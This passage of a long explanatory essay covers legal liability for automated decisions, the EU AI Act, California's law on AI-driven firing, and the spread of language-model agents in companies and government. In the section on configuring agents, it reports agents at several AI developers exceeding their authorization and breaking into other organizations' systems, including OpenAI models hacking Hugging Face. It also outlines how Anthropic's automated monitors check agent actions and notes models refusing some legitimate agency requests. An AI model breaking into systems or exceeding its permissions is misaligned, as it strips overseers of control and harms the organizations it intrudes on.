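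The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, not because the chatbot had made a contract. He also had good reason to believe the chatbot's answer, but a customer offered a C$1 flight to London by a chatbot might have no such reason.

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, was about trades made at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by its staff cut off its own trading program from outside prices, and the program stopped placing new orders. B2C2, which traded on the exchange by algorithm, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether (another cryptocurrency) for times when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded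 with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A contract can be void if one side makes a fundamental mistake and the other knows it. But no person on either side knew about these trades as they happened. The majority held that for a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time he writes the program until the trade. The majority found that B2C2's programmer had wanted to protect the firm in unusual conditions and had not expected to profit from somebody's mistake. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

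Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have recognized a mistake immediately. His test prevents windfalls but leaves firms less certain that a completed trade is final. The majority's test gives them that certainty, but it favors a programmer who gave little thought to remote possibilities.

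The majority's test is also hard to apply to a language-model agent. If a seller mistakenly quotes the hospital's purchasing agent $7 for 1,000 boxes of gloves and the agent accepts, nobody at the hospital or the model's supplier has considered the price. The agent may have generated text calling the quote an obvious error, and a court would then have to decide whether the hospital "knew" of the mistake. The Singapore judges did not need to settle this, because both programs in their case were deterministic.

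### Can applicants sue the company that built the software?

Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot on its own website. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other rejected job applicants are suing a supplier of hiring software rather than the employers who turned them down. They allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them on grounds including race, age and disability. Workday's position resembles SCHUFA's. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the company says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control.

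Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case continue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 she added that Workday is answerable under California law for its own part in the hiring, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). These rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove, and no court has found that the tools discriminate.

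The remaining claims rely on *disparate impact*, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. If a tool advanced 30 percent of applicants under 40 and 18 percent of older ones, the older applicants could point to the difference without finding an instruction in the code to reject them. But they would need the results for many applicants, because one person's rejection reveals very little.

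Much therefore depends on whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed them to do so for the age claims. She reasoned that common evidence could show how the system affected people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights). In September 2026 the applicants asked for class status, arguing that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* discusses the request). Workday replied on 10 November that the applicants cannot show the tools were used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective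 In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

That dispute is largely about whether the employers or Workday had real authority over the results. If each employer chose its own criteria and often ignored the rankings, thousands of employers shaped the results, and each rejection must be examined separately. But if one model sorted applicants in much the same way everywhere, Workday shaped the results, and a single trial could settle most of the question.

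A revised European directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, makes suppliers liable for some other kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a rejected job or loan application.

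### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on suppliers and users before harm occurs, whereas lawsuits come afterward. It classes certain systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, evaluate workers, score people's credit or assess their right to public benefits. The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

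The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the supplier's instructions, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the likely effect on people's fundamental rights before first using one.

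Many of the Act's requirements match what reviewers seem to need. For example, suppliers must help reviewers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But an organization can appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and never measure whether she catches errors, and the Act does not require it to test her by planting some.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The delay spares companies from guessing how to comply, but in the meantime people who apply for jobs or loans have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

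### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on automated discipline and dismissal that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

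The employer must give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the decision. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used, but she has no right under this law to learn how the system weighed that data, a right the Austrian phone customer won.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and usually required employers to give notice before using such a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools, HR Dive reported. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the narrower version too, because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California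 governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty scanner misses a third of the parcels a warehouse worker packs, and the software flags her as too slow. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same low count and can honestly confirm the flag. The hotline staff in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they had correct records from elsewhere. California's law allows a manager to interview witnesses or look at the employee's work, but does not require either.

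The law does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that employers and workers will fight over its meaning in court. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company might barely notice, but courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

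### Few rules on objectives

Most of these protections concern decisions about one person. OQ can find out which data lowered her score, but Article 22 gives her no say in where the bank sets its cutoff. The warehouse worker can dispute the number of parcels, but not a company policy of dismissing the slowest tenth of its staff each year. Article 22 does not protect companies that supply Amazon, because it covers only human beings.

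Courts can review individual decisions more easily than objectives, because a rejected applicant has a definite injury that a court can examine and put right, whereas the choice of an objective affects many people a little. Choosing objectives is also the job of owners and elected governments, and a judge who set a bank's cutoff would be making a management decision for the bank. But as Robodebt showed, people can win case after case while the rule that led to those cases stays in force.

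Some laws apply above the level of the individual decision. The market access rule makes brokers set limits on trading, and the Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess the risks of their recommenders. Disparate-impact law judges a screening rule by its results across all applicants. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has forbidden quotas that leave no time for meal, rest or toilet breaks. This restricts the objective directly, whether a person or a machine enforces it. Another law that Newsom signed in September 2026 leaves employers free to replace jobs with AI or other automation, but requires those that do to describe, in the notices they already send before mass layoffs, which tasks they are automating and with what kind of technology.

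### Proposals to identify agents

Courts can assign an act to an organization only if they know which organization's agent did it. That was easy with the chatbot on Air Canada's website. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case. A household assistant, asked to speed up the internet connection, creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Together they connect the house to a defense contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and every company says its own agents followed the rules.

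Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identification picks out agents with stable goals of their own, so that the law can penalize the agents directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, which would make thin identification sufficient. Arbel and colleagues reply that human owners often will not know what long-running agents are doing and so cannot prevent every harm.

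The *A-corp* is a proposed type of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate. The owner would give this to a managing agent, which could then pass on limited permissions to other agents. Since the agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, a fine would hinder them whether or not they had feelings about it. Agents that shared control carelessly would lose their resources to others with different goals, so the A-corps that survived would tend to act consistently.

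This last step is a prediction about long-run competition, and other people would bear the damage while badly run A-corps failed. The proposal may also give owners a reason to supervise their agents less. Owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but an owner who watches his agents less closely may be harder to blame. If an A-corp with $10,000 in assets causes $1 million of damage, and the victim can't show that the owner could reasonably have prevented it, she may recover only the $10,000. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as they do for some risky businesses.

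The certificate rule could also leave people in Moffatt's position worse off. An act without a certificate would not legally be the A-corp's act, so a customer might have to check for one before trusting an agent's promise. A certificate works best for acts that need legal recognition, such as selling property or taking out a loan, but the agents that connected the house to the contractor's network needed only a default password. To trace them, the law would probably also have to stop data centers, including those abroad, from running unregistered agents.

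## Language-model agents inside companies, 2023 to 2026

The A-corp is still a proposal, but since 2023 ordinary companies have given more and more of their office work to language-model agents. At first most used chatbots, which answered questions and left employees to act on the answers. Suppliers then connected the models to tools that let them search databases, edit files or send emails.

An employee can give a language-model agent an unrelated task by typing a new instruction, whereas a programmer would have had to rewrite Mrs. Fields' cookie-shop software to make it do any other job. Many more people can therefore delegate work to a machine.

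### One run, step by step

Suppose a manager at an online furniture shop tells an agent to refund the delivery fee to everyone whose October order came late. The agent's language model only generates text, so a surrounding program runs the tools. The program sends the model the company's standing instructions, a list of available tools, and the manager's message. The model returns a request to use a tool, such as a search of October's orders. The program checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the search if they allow it, and adds the results to the text it sends the model next. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final report or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

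| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager types her sentence | Define "late", or ask for a plan first |
| Permissions | The program applies the administrator's settings, which allow searches and up to $5,000 of refunds without approval | Lower the limit or remove a tool |
| Search | The agent checks 4,000 orders and finds 312 late ones | Follow the steps and interrupt |
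| Proposed action | The agent requests 312 refunds of $29, or $9,048, and the program holds the request | Approve, change or reject it |
| Action and log | The payment system sends the money, and the program records every request and result | Read the log and try to reverse mistakes |

The manager approves a request to refund 312 customers for late deliveries, but 40 of them had asked for a later date themselves. The agent had to choose a definition of "late", and the summary she saw doesn't state it. She made the formal decision to pay, but the company lost $1,160 because of the definition the agent chose. She can use the log to trace the mistake afterwards, but asking 40 customers to return $29 each would probably cost more than it recovers.

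Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. Knowing the subject helped people delegate more of the work. Those who seemed expert in it got about 12 actions from a prompt, and novices got about five.

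A model classified these decisions, and the study left out agents that run without a person in the conversation. People presumably decide less when those agents work. The count also doesn't measure how much each decision matters. Choosing the number 30 in the hospital's reordering program would probably count as an execution decision, though that number determined how often the ward ran short of gloves.

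### How many companies use agents

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses of all sizes whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures published by August 2026. The question covers every kind of AI, so the share using agents must be smaller.

The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, that 40 percent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent. The figures come from people in business describing their own companies, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. A company can also count as "scaling" agents when only one department uses them.

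Many companies are testing or using agents, but far fewer seem to let them decide alone. In 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software, all at organizations with at least 250 employees. Three quarters were testing or had introduced some form of agent, but only 15 percent were even considering a fully autonomous one. The models have improved considerably since then, so the 15 percent figure may be out of date.

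### Doubling output at a software company

Flat profits are less surprising if agents mainly produce more work that other people have to check. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

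The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in under a year.

It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is a rise of 46 percent. Two other methods put the average effect at roughly 14 and 18 percent, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have met the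 target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical code change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

Human review did not keep pace with the number of changes. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. Software reviewed 84 percent of changes by April 2026, up from 19 percent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on 21 percent of changes, down from 39 percent, and they still approved about half of all changes without comment.

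So far the company has no clear sign of damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which may mean that some of the earlier review was unnecessary. But flaws that make code harder to maintain can take years to cause trouble. The chief technology officer had set the objective, and success was measured by the number of merged changes. That number could not show that a third of the changes were being merged without a human reviewer.

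Other companies' public code follows a similar pattern, though a small group seems to account for much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor. The rate fell below 30 percent among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, but it had been only about 50 percent for this group before such agents existed. Reviewing an agent's code can also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

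### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic uses Claude agents to develop later versions of Claude. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development these agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated 26 percent of this work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5.

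A person who leads research usually chooses the question, but under Anthropic's definition an AI can lead research even when a human chose the question. The furniture shop's agent "led" the refunds in much the same way. The 26 percent is therefore strong evidence of who carries out the work, but it reveals very little about who sets the objectives.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. A Claude model might consistently overrate Claude's contribution, and staff may describe a task differently from how they did it. A constant bias would distort the 26 percent figure more than the rise since February, but the bias could have shifted if Anthropic changed the rating model or staff changed how they write up their work. Outsiders could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same records themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan,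 Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures too, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, which depends less on a rater's judgement.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, human supervision also leaves nearly all the checking of individual agent actions to software. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 blocks among more than a billion agent decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Human supervision extends beyond these 50 transcripts because staff also see the results of tasks they assign.

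METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and the models' autonomous work still contributed less.

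Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI makes 55 percent of a company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together goes only about twice as fast. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

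The company's own reports can also understate the acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August did so, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement about Anthropic instead of Anthropic's own.

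### Fewer managers and junior staff

In February 2026 the payments company Block, which owns Square and Cash App, cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a company. Block then published a plan to do without most of its permanent middle management. Software would maintain an up-to-date picture of the company from its records and give employees the information that managers used to pass along. The remaining staff would do specialist work, take charge of a particular problem for a limited time, or combine specialist work with coaching colleagues.

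In 1958, Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to shrink middle management for much the same reason. Block's plan would let employees do more without asking a manager, but it would also give a lot of influence to whoever decides which records the software uses and how it summarizes them. A manager who knows that a project is failing can say so even if the records look fine.

AI's part in these cuts is hard to separate from ordinary cost cutting. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 four years later, so it might have needed to shrink even without AI. Its share price jumped after the announcement, and a chief executive has a reason to credit AI for cuts rather than admit to hiring too many people. The number of lost jobs does not measure how many of those people's tasks agents can do.

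When Amazon eliminated about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the company's culture and too many layers of management, and said AI was not yet the main reason. He had already set a target in 2024 for more workers per manager. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service workers. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost cutting had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for the job again.

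Payroll records also suggest that companies began operating with fewer managers per employee before agents could do much office work, so agents may speed up this change but can't have started it. Gusto, a payroll company, found that managers at the small businesses it serves had a little over three people under them in 2019 and nearly six in 2024.

There is more evidence on young workers. Using American payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement across the workforce. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit some of these jobs, particularly in software. A 2025 study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger tried to account for these effects by comparing American companies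 that adopted generative AI with others. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer people, while senior employment changed little. Early adopters may still differ from other companies in other ways.

At the software company that doubled its output, AI adoption raised output by about 27 percent among individual contributors, its most junior tier, and 86 percent among managers, many of whom had previously written little code. The estimate for managers is based on only 42 people, but it fits Block's idea of coaches who also do the work. This may cause problems later if companies train fewer reviewers. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 engineers at Anthropic, who often took questions to Claude instead of colleagues and so had fewer chances for mentoring.

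### Does authority move to whoever configures the agents?

Shariff would expect power in such companies to move to the people who control the agents' objectives and permissions. If the furniture shop's administrator adds a definition of "late" to the standing instructions, every agent that reads them gets the new definition at once. A manager who announced the same definition to 500 employees would have to make sure they understood it, and some would object.

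Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, explain part of this difference with the idea of a *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. In current agents, they argue, the supplier's safety training and the system's instructions set this zone. If the zone is wide, a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned down a chain of agents that delegate to one another. They propose that agents stop and ask for clarification when a request is permitted but ambiguous. An agent built that way would have asked the manager what she meant by "late", though she would lose much of the benefit of delegating if it asked about everything.

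If Shariff is right, changing the configuration should change what an organization does even when nobody else changes anything. The pricing experiment with GPT-4 supports this, because rewording a few phrases in the instructions noticeably changed prices. Shariff's view also implies that people without control over the configuration lose influence, but the evidence for this is mixed. The developers' output followed their own use of AI much more closely than their chief technology officer's announcement. In the Claude Code sessions, users still made most of the planning decisions, and experts got more done per instruction.

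In both examples, people write their own instructions and can run the code to see whether it works. A customer-service worker whose company has fixed the agent's script has much less say, and so does a customer who asks it for a refund. Several people also share control of the configuration, as with the glove order, so the furniture shop's administrator may be able to stop a refund but not change how the model interprets "late".

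Configuring an agent also does not guarantee that it will stay within its limits. In 2026, agents at several AI developers acted outside their authorization, and some broke into other organizations' systems. The developers had chosen the tasks, but nobody in charge had asked for the break-ins. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

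These incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent exceeds its permissions, because many happened while developers were testing or training powerful models. But those developers know their models better than any customer does, and their instructions still failed. A ban on leaving the company's network, like the hospital's spending limit, is safer when the surrounding systems enforce it than when it is left to the agent's instructions, provided the agent can't find a way around it.

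Executives kept the formal authority to stop the agents, but OpenAI used it only after learning what the agents had done. In the break-ins, executives lost control of what the agents did, and the engineers who had configured the agents did not gain it. This is a difficulty for Shariff's claim, which assumes that when one part of an organization loses leverage, another part gains it.

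## Language-model agents in government, and the suppliers behind them

Government agencies buy language models from the same few companies as everyone else but have been slower to let them act. Amy Gleason heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a White House technology unit. In November 2026 she said that staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use models to compare and analyze documents but had no agents, MeriTalk reports. She had used an agent for a personal matter, a tax refund she was owed by the city of Washington. The agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, uploaded the bill, and followed up by phone.

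Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. An entry can be a small trial or a tool that thousands of people use every day, so the count is a poor measure of how much work the software does.

At a Washington conference in October 2026, officials described some of the more established uses (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The State Department has a chatbot that saves users about two hours a week, by one official's estimate, and another tool that monitors the media. The National Institutes of Health has moved on from personal assistants to single-purpose applications. In September, the White House opened America.gov as a single public entry point to federal information.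 It plans to add passport renewals and Medicare enrollment, and later to let the site act on a user's behalf. Gleason warned of a problem with that last step: an agent with a person's login can do everything that person can, even if she wanted help with only one form.

Virginia has used agents to scan its regulations, and PYMNTS credits the effort with finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. Much of that probably had other causes, because the state began cutting regulations in 2022 and introduced the agents only in 2025.

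The use of agents has gone further in software security. Organizations in a pilot of Anthropic's security model reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used the model to review eight live systems in 12 days, which the company said had previously taken a larger team months. People still verify the flaws and approve the repairs, and Anthropic expects that checking to become the bottleneck. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organizations fixed.

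In all these uses, the software prepares work for a person, as it would in Albania's planned purchasing system. Clear examples of a language-model agent that grants or refuses a benefit by itself are hard to find. PYMNTS reports that more than half of federal agencies plan to pilot agents, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them and fewer than a third have a documented way to switch one off.

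### Review after staff cuts

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and leads on security at the US Department of Agriculture, told the October conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after the government's cuts. "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said. He wants agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring of the network. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser on IT at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping people in the loop. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, and said whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences".

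Both men work in IT and were probably thinking more about networks than benefit claims, and Rojas was not announcing department policy. But his department also runs the country's largest food-aid program, where his point about resources would apply too.

Staff cuts can end meaningful review without anyone changing the policy. An office of 40 reviewers with seven hours a day each can spend three minutes on each of 5,600 files. If it loses 30 of them while software doubles the number of files, the remaining ten have 22.5 seconds per file. The rule that a person must approve every file is still in force, and every file still has a person's name on it. (Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds, had even less time.)

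The ten reviewers could instead check 1,400 files, one in eight, for three minutes per file and let the rest through unread. If they chose those files at random, the office would at least learn its error rate. Rojas's position is more candid than a rule the reviewers don't have time to follow.

However, his safeguards limit what an agent can reach, so they can't detect a wrong decision within those limits. Robodebt's false debts, for example, would have passed any check on permissions. A trading firm's software can reject an order that is visibly too large, but a wrongful refusal of food aid looks the same as a correct one until somebody opens the file.

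Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in the United Kingdom react to the use of AI in government decisions. Participants read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some made by officials and some with AI. When the description stressed efficiency, AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When it mentioned that the decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, trust and sense of control both fell sharply. People who read about a refusal may react differently from people who receive one, but the result suggests that an agency could win approval for automation at first and lose it later.

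### Drafting rules with AI

To make a rule, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones, and issues the final text with its reasons. Language models can help at every stage. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the administration's cost-cutting team had built a tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to eliminate half of them. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules.

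Junior staff have always drafted what the head of an agency signs, so a draft is not unlawful just because a machine wrote it. But it can cause trouble if someone sues, because a court judges the agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. This applies to repeals too. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

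A more recent example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), concerns a dispute with a supplier rather than a regulation. Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, repeated the Supreme Court's demand for "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine. She rejected a rationale that officials had apparently put together after the decision. With a language model, an official who has already decided to repeal a rule can get ten plausible pages of justification in a minute, and those pages may have nothing to do with why she made the decision. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

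A model that sorts public comments can hide an objection the agency needs to answer. Suppose an agency receives 60,000 comments on a proposed rule and a model groups them into 30 themes. In one comment, an engineer points out that the rule requires a part nobody manufactures, and the model files it under "cost concerns". The agency never answers the point, and a court may strike down the rule. Staff could reduce the risk by reading the comments that resemble no others. Keeping the prompts would also help, because a model told to "list the arguments for repeal" will write a different memo from one asked "should we repeal this?"

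### What a supplier builds into a model

In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. According to Lin's order, that model has three kinds of limit: training makes some answers unlikely, separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy that rules out certain applications. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement so that the agency could do its work.

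Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has looser limits. Its monitoring can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the results. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. An agency can read that policy before signing, but no comparable document lists everything that training has made the model unlikely to do.

Park calls the range of recommendations that a model can still produce after this training its *behavioural feasible set*. Let *p* be the probability that a model recommends its default option when nobody pushes it. Park measures the size of a push by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To bring the model down to an even split between two options, a prompt must achieve a shift of at least

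−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)).

This is 0.51 if *p* is 0.9, 1.61 if it is 0.99, and 2.76 if it is 0.999. A default that looks only slightly firmer can therefore take several times as much pressure to overturn. In Park's model, the supplier's training sets the maximum shift that any prompt can produce.

Customers can't observe that maximum, so Park tested whether ordinary pressure was enough. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor. Each model answered 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, and competition. The table shows how often pressure changed a model's majority answer in dilemmas where it had favored caution without pressure.

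| Model | Dilemmas with a cautious default | Recommendation reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama, before instruction and alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 cases |
| Llama, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Suppliers also differed by subject. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed in 78 percent of cases and Claude in 11 percent. In a second experiment, two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority. Before training, Llama put shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers first 8 percent of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28 percent of the time and customers first 42 percent. An organization that chooses a model therefore also chooses some of its priorities, probably without knowing which.

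The results are weaker evidence of how rigid a model would be when used by an agency. Park kept the prompts deliberately simple, while a real agency would supply pages of law and evidence. The untrained Llama started close to an even split, so a small push could reverse its choices, and some of its flexibility may have reflected the lack of a strong initial preference. The before-and-after comparison covers one small model, and Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions. A model that refuses to drop a food-safety precaution when the company is short of money may also be giving good advice. Cases where the law requires what the model resists are harder for a government.

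### A dollar for the first year

Suppliers also gain influence through price. In August 2025, under agreements with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency. Such offers let agencies find out cheaply what the models are good for, and also give staff a year to build their work around one supplier's product.

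At a more ordinary price of $30 per person per month, an agency with 20,000 users would pay $7.2 million a year. Switching to a rival that charges $20 would save the agency $2.4 million a year. But if rewriting prompts, retraining staff and repeating the security reviews cost $5 million, the agency would need more than two years to recover that money, so the first supplier can charge much more than its rival before switching is worthwhile.

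Wuttke and colleagues note that standard principal-agent models let the principal make take-it-or-leave-it offers, whereas vendors often impose constraints on governments. An agency can protect itself by using a platform that offers several companies' models, such as GSA's USAi. In February 2026, GSA removed all of Anthropic's models from USAi at once, for reasons other than price.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

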